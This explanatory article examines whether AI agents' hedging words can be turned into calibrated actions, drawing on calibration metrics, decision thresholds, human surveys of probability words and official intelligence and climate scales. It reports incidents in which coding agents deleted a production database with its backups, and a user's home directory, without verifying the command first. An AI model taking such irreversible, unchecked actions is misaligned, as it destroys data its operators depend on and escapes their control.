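# Can an AI agent's hedging words be turned into reliably calibrated actions?

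## What does it take to act on a word like "probably"?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that can use tools. It reads the state of some system, chooses an action (run a command, send a message, ask a person), reads the result and chooses again. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model built for such choices, lists selecting tools, routing requests and choosing among predefined actions as decisions that language models now make. The text a model writes before making a decision often contains hedging words, which are words or phrases such as "possibly", "likely" or "I think" that signal how sure the speaker is.

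Suppose an agent has to free disk space on a company's server. It finds a folder of old files, checks when a program last opened them, and reports that they are "probably unused". Its next command will delete them. Whether that command is a good idea depends on a series of steps, and choosing the word "probably" is only one of them.

### From evidence to action

The chain starts with evidence, such as dates, file names or a note in a configuration file. The network uses this evidence to form an internal estimate. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied this stage in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly using trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. They had the model rate its confidence in its own answers. At the token right after the answer, they replaced the activations (the numbers that pass through the network) from a high-confidence question with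 those from a low-confidence one. The reported confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The estimate apparently forms while the model produces the answer, and the model retrieves it later when the prompt calls for a rating.

An estimate of this kind can be no better than the evidence behind it. Eleven months of access records may contain no trace of a program that runs once a year for the annual accounts. The evidence may also concern the wrong object. In the case reported in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the tool mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup.

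The agent then has to put its estimate into words, and information gets lost in this step. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) diagnoses a "readout failure" in the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, meaning that signals inside the model separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it expresses. The wording also depends on things other than uncertainty. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models under different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. The role affected whether the models expressed uncertainty in words, in numbers, in both or not at all. Earlier work that they review found that reward models, which score answers during training, gave negative scores to statements with weakening hedges. So a system prompt that casts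 the agent as a deferential assistant might change "almost certainly unused" to "probably unused" with no change in what the agent knows about the files.

Readers, whether human or software, attach a number to the word, but they disagree about which number. According to studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Even if readers agree on a number, they still need to know which claim it applies to. If each of 50 files has a 99% chance of being unused, and the chances are independent, the chance that all 50 are unused is about 61%. "They are probably unused" could describe either figure. An unused file may also be unsafe to delete, since a company may have to keep tax records that nobody opens.

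To act on a word like "probably", an agent has to compare the probability it stands for with an action threshold, the probability of being right above which acting has a higher expected value than holding back. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, model the choice between answering a question and abstaining as two stages, in which the language model forms a confidence and then compares it with a threshold. The second stage can fail even when the first works. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models in the prompt what the penalty for a wrong answer was, and the models kept answering nearly everything even when the penalty was 100 times the reward.

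The last step is the action itself, along with any check that could stop it. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Futurism reported the founder's complaint that the agent could delete the data without a confirmation step. He also told Futurism that when he questioned the model, it replied that it had "guessed" the command would affect only staging, the company's test environment, and "didn't verify". The model generated that explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what the model computed beforehand. The lack of a confirmation step is more clear-cut, and different hedging words would not have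 fixed it.

### Three confidence signals

Hedging words, which papers also call epistemic markers or verbal probability expressions, appear in ordinary text, so using them requires no special prompt or access to the model's internals. But software cannot compare a word with a threshold, so someone has to supply a word table that assigns each hedging word a probability, taken from human readers or from the model's past accuracy. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, think a single number per word is the wrong target. They had native speakers of seven languages give a lower and an upper bound for each expression, and fitted a probability distribution to the bounds. A hedge may also be missing. Ulmer and colleagues recount a March 2025 Columbia Journalism Review test in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the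 time and hedged in 7.5% of its responses. With a model like that, the server's owner could conclude very little from an unhedged "these files are unused".

Stated confidence is a number, such as 80%, that a model gives when asked how sure it is. A model can also be asked to choose from a fixed list of labels. In their abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues offered ten, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the prompt defined each as a tenth of the scale. Both methods work with any model that accepts text. Terranova and colleagues observed that models seem to favour multiples of five, so the numbers are coarser than they look. Small models may not produce a usable number. In the pilot for *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), the best of three prompts got a readable confidence from one model, SmolVLM, in one trial of five.

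Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Token confidence is the probability that this distribution assigns to the answer, rather than a confidence the model states in words. For a multiple-choice question, it is the largest of the probabilities of A, B, C and D after they are rescaled to sum to one. Allahyar and colleagues illustrate the kind of output they want with a customer whose parcel arrived damaged: refund 0.64, replace 0.21, escalate 0.11 and ask for more information 0.04. Free text has no single answer token, so a common substitute is the average probability of the tokens the model wrote. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* uses this average.

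That average is a strange quantity to act on because it measures how predictable the wording is. Terranova and colleagues describe it as a signal of text fluency. In the sentence "the files are probably unused", for example, a model can give very high probability to the token "probably" because a hedge is expected there. A more sensible procedure would be to ask the model a yes-or-no question ("Is it safe to delete this folder?") and read the probability of "yes". That requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

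### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good in two different ways. Calibration means that confidence matches frequency, so about 80% of the claims given 80% confidence are true. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers are used.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped by similar confidence, and ECE is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. Zero is best. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome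 is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, gets 60 right, and states 60% confidence in every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to hold back. All 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied, so AUROC is 0.5. The table compares this constant signal with two invented alternatives for the same 100 answers.

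| Signal | Confidence attached | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60% on all 100 answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Sorting | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Inflated | 99% on the first 50, 80% on the other 50 | 0.295 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

The inflated signal has the worst ECE and the worst Brier score of the three, and yet it is more useful than the flat one to somebody who knows its record, because reading "99%" as 90% and "80%" as 30% turns it into the sorting signal. Nothing comparable can rescue the flat signal. The same asymmetry appears in real corrections. Kumaran and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, to bring ECE down, and they treat AUROC as unaffected because the order of the confidences stays the same. (This holds exactly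 with two options. With four, as in their test, some answers can change places.)

Three results give a sense of the scale of ECE. GLiDE, the model from Fastino Labs, scored 0.02 on a public leaderboard of decision tasks. Kumaran and colleagues called Gemma 3 27B "reasonably well calibrated" at 0.12, with an AUROC of 0.71. Wang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.50 for Gemini 3 Flash on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where its stated confidence averaged 89%. The tasks differ too much for these figures to rank the models.

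A low ECE can also hide the error that matters most to an agent. If a model gives 97% confidence to a tenth of its answers but only 77% of those are right, and it is perfectly calibrated on the rest, its ECE is 0.02, the same as GLiDE's. An agent that acts only when confidence exceeds 95% would act on exactly those overconfident answers.

### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that deleting the folder is right. Deleting brings a gain *G* if it is right and a loss *L* if it is wrong, and holding back brings 0. The expected value of deleting is then *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is at least zero when *p*(*G* + *L*) ≥ *L*, which gives the rule:

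act when *p* ≥ *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss *L* to the gain *G*. It is 0.5 when they are equal and 19/20, or 0.95, when *L* is 19 times *G*. Wang and colleagues use the same rule with the gain fixed at 1. Allahyar and colleagues write it in terms of two errors, dividing the loss from a wrong "yes" by the sum of the losses from a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no". The versions agree if we count the forgone gain as the loss from a wrong "no".

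Suppose the freed disk space is worth $10 and losing files that somebody needs would cost $190. The threshold for deleting is then 0.95, which "probably" does not obviously reach. If the word means 80%, deleting has an expected value of minus $30. Even at 90%, the expected loss is $10. If there is a backup, and restoring the folder would take only $10 of somebody's time, the threshold drops to 0.5 and "probably" is enough on the same evidence. The rule changes if the agent can also ask a person first.

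If the loss equals the gain, the flat signal in the table leads the agent to act on all 100 answers, for a total of 60*G* − 40*G* = 20*G*. The sorting signal leads it to act only on the better 50, for a total of 40*G*. If the loss is 19*G*, the threshold for acting rises to 0.95. Neither signal reaches it, so the agent does nothing and loses nothing. The inflated signal leads the agent to act on the 50 answers marked 99%. Five of those are wrong, so the total is 45*G* − 95*G* = −50*G*.

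Because *G* and *L* depend on the situation, not the model, Allahyar and colleagues have the model supply probabilities and the application that calls it set the threshold, which can be changed without retraining. If wrongly deleted files would cost $10,000, the threshold for freeing the $10 of disk space is about 0.999. Calculating that threshold is easier than establishing that the agent's confidence is well calibrated at that level. Even with no errors, it would take roughly 3,000 comparable deletions to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong.

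## What numbers do people attach to probability words?

One way to get numbers for a word table is to ask people what number they attach to each word. Psychologists have been doing this since the 1960s with students, nurses, auditors, intelligence analysts and others. People largely agree on the order of the words but much less on the numbers, which are needed to set an action threshold.

### How researchers measure a word

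The simplest method is the direct estimate: researchers show people a phrase and ask for one number. *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (Lichtenstein and Newman, 1967) used this method with 188 people and 41 words and phrases. The resulting estimates were 0.79 for "quite likely" and 0.11 for "quite unlikely".

Other researchers ask for a range, because a single number doesn't show how widely a word's meaning can vary. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ruth Beyth-Marom's *How Probable is Probable?* (1982) supplied numerical ranges, and combines them with data from other studies in a table of 115 expressions. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues asked 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, for a minimum, a best estimate and a maximum.

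A range still treats every probability inside it as fitting the word equally well. A reader who accepts anything from 55% to 90% for "likely" may find 75% a much better fit than 56%. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) captured this with membership functions μ(*p*), which score how well a word describes each probability *p*, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

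Wintle and colleagues drew a simple version by joining each person's three answers with straight lines. If someone answers 55%, 75% and 90% for "likely", membership rises from 0 at 55% to 1 at 75% and falls back to 0 at 90%. There are two common ways to reduce the function to one number. One is to take the peak, here 75%. The other is to average the probabilities, weighted by membership:

*W* = ∫ *p* μ(*p*) d*p* / ∫ μ(*p*) d*p*

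For this reader, *W* is about 73%. A score of 0.67 at 80% means that "likely" describes 80% fairly well, not that the speaker has a 67% chance of meaning 80%. The scores don't form a probability distribution, so they need not sum to 1. If the action threshold is 75%, then 70% and 80% fall on opposite sides of it, even though "likely" fits them about equally well (0.75 and 0.67).

In *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) measured how well phrases described different probabilities without showing numbers to the 20 graduate students they tested. The students saw discs divided into a red and a yellow sector and imagined spinning a pointer over them. In one task, they moved an arrow to show how well a phrase described the chance of landing on yellow. In another, they saw two discs and showed which one the phrase described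 better, and by how much. Each task produced a curve showing how well a phrase fit each probability. The two curves had similar shapes for the same person and phrase, but the arrow ratings made the phrases look vaguer.

The way people are asked seems to have little effect on the typical numbers they give. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989) asked participants for the best number for each expression, the range of numbers that would suit it, and the expressions that would suit each multiple of 5%. The three sets of results agreed closely.

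### The numbers

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) tabulates the average probabilities from 20 studies of 52 expressions. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. "Certain" averaged 95% and "impossible" 1%. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly from study to study, and Mosteller and Youtz thought the averages might be good enough to codify.

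Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, are more cautious. Their meta-analysis covers 35 expressions in 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018, with sample sizes from 11 to 683 people (median 70). The combined means run from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". For 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. This doesn't contradict Mosteller and Youtz, since a difference can be statistically significant and still small, but not every new group of readers will reproduce the combined means. Even the mean for "impossible" rose from 1% in Mosteller and Youtz's review to 7% in this one. Most of the samples were students, and only one consisted of patients.

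The largest open dataset comes from an online quiz that Adam Kucharski describes in *CAPphrase* (2026). Participants gave a number for each of 19 phrases and also judged which of two phrases conveyed the higher probability. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated these figures from the answers of 5,174 people:

| Phrase | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
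| Highly unlikely | 9.2% | 5% | 12.4 | 1–20% |
| Unlikely | 19.0% | 20% | 11.3 | 5–30% |
| Might happen | 40.0% | 40% | 17.7 | 15–60% |
| Likely | 72.6% | 75% | 10.3 | 60–85% |
| Probable | 71.4% | 75% | 12.0 | 60–85% |
| Highly likely | 85.3% | 90% | 10.9 | 75–95% |
| Almost certain | 94.0% | 95% | 5.8 | 90–99% |

These people chose to take a quiz about probability words, and most of those who named a country live in Britain or the United States. Still, their figures match those from a smaller survey by Wintle and colleagues, whose participants put "likely" at 75% and "unlikely" at 22% on average when they saw the words without context. The medians are less precise than they look. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than half of the answers were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5.

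Mosteller and Youtz also proposed that a modifier like "very" halves the distance between a word's probability and the nearest end of the scale. This rule fits well with Kucharski's data, which were published 36 years later. "Likely" averages 72.6%, or 27.4 points below 100%, so "highly likely" should be about 86%, and participants gave 85%. "Unlikely" averages 19%, so "highly unlikely" should be 9.5%, and they gave 9.2%. However, Rapoport and colleagues found no consistent effect for "rather".

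### Why readings differ

The middle 80% of Kucharski's participants put "likely" between 60% and 85%, and knowing a reader's country or age would not narrow that range much. Kucharski estimated that Americans gave numbers 1.03 times as high as Britons did, and that people aged 55 to 64 gave numbers 0.97 times as high as people aged 35 to 44. He asks whether such differences matter in practice. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (1986), Kong, Barnett and Mosteller found that physicians, medical students and other medical professionals gave almost the same medians for 12 expressions. So most of the disagreement is between individuals, yet people naively assume that others share their interpretation, as Ho, Budescu and colleagues write in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015).

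People also choose different words for the same probability. In a 1988 experiment described in *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995), 20 people came up with 111 different phrases for 11 probabilities. But when Dhami and Wallsten (2005) had participants' vocabularies ranked from least to most probable, phrases at the same rank had similar meanings even when the words differed. Vogel and colleagues cite a comparison in which British, Greek and Malaysian respondents ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers.

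A shared ranking of probability words helps to sort an agent's claims from least to most certain, but it doesn't show whether a claim's probability is above 0.95. Even the sorting fails for near-synonyms, since Kucharski's participants split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" is more probable.

A single person also uses the same word for a range of probabilities. Wallsten and Budescu report that the median range individuals gave was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and over 50 for "possible". In the 1988 experiment, participants labelled the same spinners several times. In about half of the cases, the probabilities to which one person applied a phrase varied more than its use did between people.

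That looseness exists even when a person's meanings don't change over time. In the study by Rapoport and colleagues, the students' membership functions were stable across sessions, generally a day or two apart. A person may call both 65% and 80% "likely" on Monday and do the same on Wednesday. The looseness shows up when two phrases are close in meaning. *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an analysis of Kucharski's data that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 produced on its own, compares people's choices between two phrases with the numbers they gave for them. The choices agreed with the numbers 99% of the time when a person's two numbers were more than 40 points apart, but only 73% of the time when they were less than 5 points apart. A word table fitted to a single user would therefore remove the differences between people but still leave a good deal of vagueness.

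The number a reader attaches to a phrase also depends on context, including the base rate, which is how often such events happen anyway. A reader told that snow is "likely" tomorrow may picture a higher chance in January than in April. If the forecaster has already allowed for the season, that reader counts it twice. Prior belief also matters. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarises work by Belem and colleagues in which readers give the same phrase a higher number when it accompanies a statement they already believe. Language models show this effect more strongly than people do.

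The average number people attach to a probability word can vary widely with the subject. In a study by Wintle and colleagues, participants who read sentences from American intelligence reports put "likely" at 73% and "unlikely" at 29%. In an earlier study led by David Budescu, which used sentences from United Nations climate reports, the averages were 54% and 44%, so a table of values from the first study would badly misdescribe the readers in the second. The subject may not explain all of the gap, because the two studies also differed in the official definitions they showed to some participants. But people's views on climate change did correlate with how they read the phrases.

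People also tend to read a higher probability into the same phrase when the outcome is worse. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) explain this by politeness. Speakers use phrases such as "you might be misinformed" to soften an unwelcome message as well as to express doubt. When a doctor calls a serious illness "possible", the patient may take the hedge for tact and conclude that the doctor is fairly sure. This makes sense in conversation, but it causes double-counting when the probability is compared with a threshold, because *L* / (*G* + *L*) already includes the loss. Someone who reads "possibly still needed" as a higher probability because losing the files would be terrible, and then applies a strict threshold, has counted the loss twice.

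People also call the most typical value in a distribution "likely", even when its probability is low, according to *What is a "likely" amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022). An agent that names finance as the "likely owner" of a folder may mean only that finance is the best guess among ten candidates, with a probability of perhaps 25%.

### "Possible", "unlikely" and "doubtful"

Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as an exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Petridis and colleagues describe two groups of readers, one that puts the word near zero and another that puts it near 50%. The human average in their benchmark, about 37%, falls between the groups and represents neither. The split is plausibly due to the word having two meanings. It can mean that nothing rules an event out, which is true even of an event with a probability of 1%, or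 it can be a rough estimate somewhere in the middle of the scale. Adding an adjective does not necessarily reduce the disagreement. In Thimons's figures, "realistic possibility" has the largest standard deviation of all 19 phrases, 20.5 points, and its 10th and 90th percentiles are 25% and 80%.

Several studies have found that people read negative words less precisely than positive ones. In the data from Wintle and colleagues, the best estimates had a standard deviation of 20.7 points for "unlikely" and 13.0 for "likely". They offer two explanations. One is that a positive phrase directs attention to reasons something would happen, while a negative phrase directs attention to it not happening, without specifying what would happen instead. The other is that people notice what happens more readily than what doesn't, so they get less practice at judging unlikely events.

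The effect nearly disappears in Kucharski's larger sample, where the standard deviations are 11.3 for "unlikely" and 10.3 for "likely", and both words have a 25-point gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Some of the extra spread in negative words may come from misreading. Kucharski removes extreme answers from his analysis because some people may have misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", but Thimons's figures still include them.

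Another asymmetry is better supported. Reagan and colleagues found that positive expressions generally lie closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. In the benchmark that Petridis and colleagues use, the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% instead of 100%. Whether an agent acts can therefore depend on how a claim is worded. By Lichtenstein and Newman's values, a folder described as "quite likely to be unused" has a 79% chance of being unused, while the same folder described as "quite unlikely to be in use" has an 89% chance. An agent with a threshold of 85% would delete the folder only if it were described the second way.

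Probability phrases also have a direction, apart from any number, which psychologists call directionality. "There is a small chance that the backup is complete" draws attention to the backup being complete, while "It is doubtful that the backup is complete" draws attention to its being incomplete, even if a reader would put both at 10%. Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003), in *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*, credit Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun with suggesting that most probability phrases are either positive or negative in this way. Directionality affects decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of being effective as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a control group had given the two phrases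 the same numbers.

In a paper published in November 2026, Hidehito Honda, Hirokazu Kumazaki and Kazuhiro Ueda studied how this balance between number and direction differs from person to person. The University of Tokyo describes their experiment in *What's the chance of that?* (2026). The 48 autistic and 90 non-autistic participants each imagined a friend who was considering an expensive migraine treatment, and decided how strongly to recommend it based on a doctor's statement about its chance of success. The statement used a number ("a 30% chance"), a positive phrase ("it is possible") or a negative one ("it is unlikely to succeed"). Participants also translated the phrases into numbers, and the autistic participants tended to give different phrases more similar numbers than the non-autistic participants did.

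The decisions fell into three patterns. One group, mostly autistic, responded relatively strongly to the positive or negative wording and less to the numbers they had inferred. A mostly non-autistic group did the reverse, and a mixed group gave both about equal weight. The participants varied in age and intellectual ability, so the researchers do not attribute the differences to autism alone. The finding that matters most for an agent that asks a person for approval is more general: two people can assign the same number to a phrase and still decide differently, because one of them is responding to its positive or negative wording.

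### How many readers would act on "likely"?

The published spreads are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose, as before, that deleting a folder frees $10 worth of disk space, and that the agent reports that the folder is "likely" unused. Each reader turns the word into a number and deletes the folder if the number reaches the threshold. Because the 10th percentile for "likely" is 60%, the median 75% and the 90th percentile 85%, the share of readers who would delete must lie within these limits:

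| Loss if wrong | Action threshold | Share of readers who would delete |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 0.60 | at least 90% |
| $30 | 0.75 | at least 50% |
| $40 | 0.80 | between 10% and 50% |
| $190 | 0.95 | at most 10% |

Suppose also that 75% of the folders this agent calls "likely" unused are in fact unused. With a loss of $40, each deletion costs $2.50 on average, yet between a tenth and a half of readers would delete the folder. With a loss of $15, each deletion gains $3.75 on average, yet up to a tenth of readers would not delete it. These readers all have the same evidence and face the same costs, and differ only in what they take "likely" to mean.

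Even a strong phrase like "almost certain" leaves the chance of error unclear, and an agent needs to know that chance before doing something irreversible. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of people's answers, the implied chance of error falls from 10% to 1%. Thimons concludes that the vocabulary for near-certainty is quite reliable, since "almost certain" has a standard deviation of only 5.8 points. That is right in percentage points, but the largest loss worth risking varies much more. It is 9 times the possible gain for a reader who takes the phrase to mean 90%, and 99 times for one who takes it to mean 99%.

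### The case for words

People still like using words, at least when they are the ones speaking. Vogel and colleagues cite a study by Brun and Teigen in which physicians preferred to give probabilities in words, while their patients preferred to receive them as numbers. Ho and colleagues suggest that people use words because they feel more natural and because a number can imply precision that the evidence doesn't support. Using the legal standard of "reasonable doubt" as an example, they add that a number may make the speaker more accountable and expose errors of judgment, which is a reason for speakers to avoid numbers and for listeners to ask for them.

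The worry about false precision is fair, because an agent with eleven months of access records has no good basis for choosing 83% over 78%. Using "probably" avoids that choice. Wallsten and Budescu argue that words can convey more than a rough position on the scale, including which values within a range the speaker favours. In *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022), Teigen adds that words carry information about the situation in which someone is speaking. But numbers can also express vagueness. As Wallsten and Budescu acknowledge, an interval such as "70% to 90%" shows both where the estimate lies and how imprecise it is. Software can also compare the interval's lower end with a threshold.

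Wallsten and Budescu conclude from the experiments they review that decision theorists' usual advice to use numbers for anything important is "not uniformly correct". Their explanation is that people keep a word's meaning vague while they gather and combine information, then narrow it, possibly to a single point, when they have to choose.

Experiments with lotteries suggest that people do this narrowing in a fairly orderly way. In one, participants chose repeatedly between lotteries with equal prizes, with the chance of winning given as a word or a number, and the researchers used membership functions to predict their choices. In another, forecasters described chance events in words and in numbers, and other people bid on lotteries that depended on those events. The bids generally fit the bidders' own membership functions for the forecasters' phrases. So a decision made from a word need not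 be arbitrary, but to predict it the researchers had to measure what the word meant to the person deciding.

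## Did official scales make probability words dependable?

If readers attach different numbers to the same word, an organisation can publish a scale that fixes what each word means. American intelligence officials first tried this in the 1950s. Britain's intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, now have their own scales. People use these scales for serious decisions, and researchers have tested several of them.

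### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment for policymakers, which concluded that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

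So the board had agreed on a phrase but not on an estimate. Kent found this more disturbing than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the members had worked on the text together. If each member had first written down a number, they would have seen that some thought an attack probable and others improbable.

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but gave up because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and readers would not notice them. They then started from the numbers and allowed only five levels: "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). No term covered 15%, which falls between the two lowest levels.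 Kent was also not entirely consistent, since he treated "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not" but told readers it meant a one-in-four chance.

Kent kept "possible" for events to which nobody could assign odds, and banned adjectives in front of it. He also noticed a problem with stacked hedges. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, a reader who multiplies them would take "we believe it is likely" to mean about 56%. Writers almost never intend that, so Kent would have counted only "likely". A program that reads "I think the files are probably unused" also needs a rule for stacked hedges.

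The agencies did not adopt the chart. Some offices pinned it to the wall, and some officials laughed at it. Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible", which suggest odds that the evidence can't support. Kent thought this was fudging, but he admitted that many readers are poets too and may miss the meaning of a carefully chosen word. The chart was also hard to enforce. If the director of the CIA rewrote a sentence by hand at the final review, nobody would tell him that his phrase was not on the chart.

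Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published in the same issue of the CIA's journal as Kent's article. He counted a consensus on an expression when at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one. Sixteen of the 41 expressions met this standard, including "probably" and "likely". Agreement was strongest on "almost certainly", which 99% of analysts placed within 10 points of 90%. Thirteen years after the Yugoslav estimate, there was still no consensus on "serious possibility". Only 49% of analysts and 55% of policy officers came within 10 points of their group's most common answer.

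Policy officers also tended to give lower numbers than analysts, so the people acting on the estimates took them as weaker than the writers meant. Wark's test was also lenient, because his agreed range for "likely", 60% to 80%, is wide enough to include many action thresholds.

### The trial of percentages

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, tried numbers instead. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reconstructs the episode from declassified files. Senior Pentagon officials had complained for years about vague language, and the agency's leaders thought that if weather forecasters could give percentages, analysts could too. In January 1976 the DIA began printing a percentage and a letter beside judgments in some of its reports. The percentage gave the probability that the judgment was right, and the letter, from A to C, gave the analyst's confidence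 in the sources.

The agency then asked 750 readers for their views, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. From July 1976 the DIA put percentages on all major judgments in one series of reports and dropped the letters. The practice lasted at least until August 1977, and probably for about two more years.

Marchio found no definitive explanation for why the use of percentages ended. The officials who had pushed for it left, and none of the 97 producers and readers of intelligence interviewed for a 1977 study mentioned the numbers as an example to follow. A former DIA analyst told him that the percentages did not always work well, partly because some analysts had too little training and partly because the agency did not consistently track which judgments came true. The inconsistent tracking matters most here, because the survey showed that a self-selected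 sixth of the readers liked the percentages, but not whether events given 70% happened 70% of the time.

### One word, several ranges

The attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons renewed the pressure on US intelligence agencies to explain their uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies, published the current US scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203. Analysts who express a likelihood must use a term from one of two parallel lists. Each pair of matching terms, such as "likely" and "probable", has a range of probabilities.

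The table compares the seven American bands with those in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) and those for climate scientists in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

| US term | US | UK | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 95% to under 100% | 99–100% ("virtually certain") |
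| Very likely | 80–95% | 80–90% ("highly likely") | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 40% to under 50% ("realistic possibility") | 33–66% ("about as likely as not") |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 10–20% ("highly unlikely") | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | above 0% to 5% ("remote chance") | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") |

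An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in an American or British intelligence report, but "about as likely as not" in an IPCC climate report. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" only on the American scale. The American probability bands meet end to end, while the British ones leave gaps of about five percentage points and have no term for an even chance. The IPCC's bands overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely".

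These differences can reverse a decision. Suppose a program acts only when the probability is at least 85%, and to be cautious it uses the lowest probability in each term's range. It would act on "very likely" under the IPCC's scale, where the range starts at 90%, but not under the American one, where it starts at 80%.

Official meanings also change over time. An older scale from the UK's Defence Intelligence, which Ho and colleagues reproduce, put "unlikely" at 15–20%. The 2025 British range is 25–35%, so the two do not overlap. A program that reads old reports would have to identify which scale each writer was using.

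"Realistic possibility" divided Kucharski's participants more than any other phrase, yet the UK government's range for it is 10 percentage points wide. The government says its terms and ranges match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible, which is hard to believe of this phrase.

### Likelihood and confidence

ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen or is true. Confidence is how solid the basis for that judgment is, including the quality and quantity of the sources. ODNI forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

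An agent might call two folders "probably unused" and mean 80% both times. For one, it has complete access records for hundreds of similar folders, four-fifths of which were never opened again. For the other, it has only a folder name that sounds old. If the agent has to decide at once, and 80% is its best estimate for both, deleting either folder has the same expected value. But if it can check first, checking is much more likely to change the second estimate. The owner can't tell from "probably" alone which folder needs the check.

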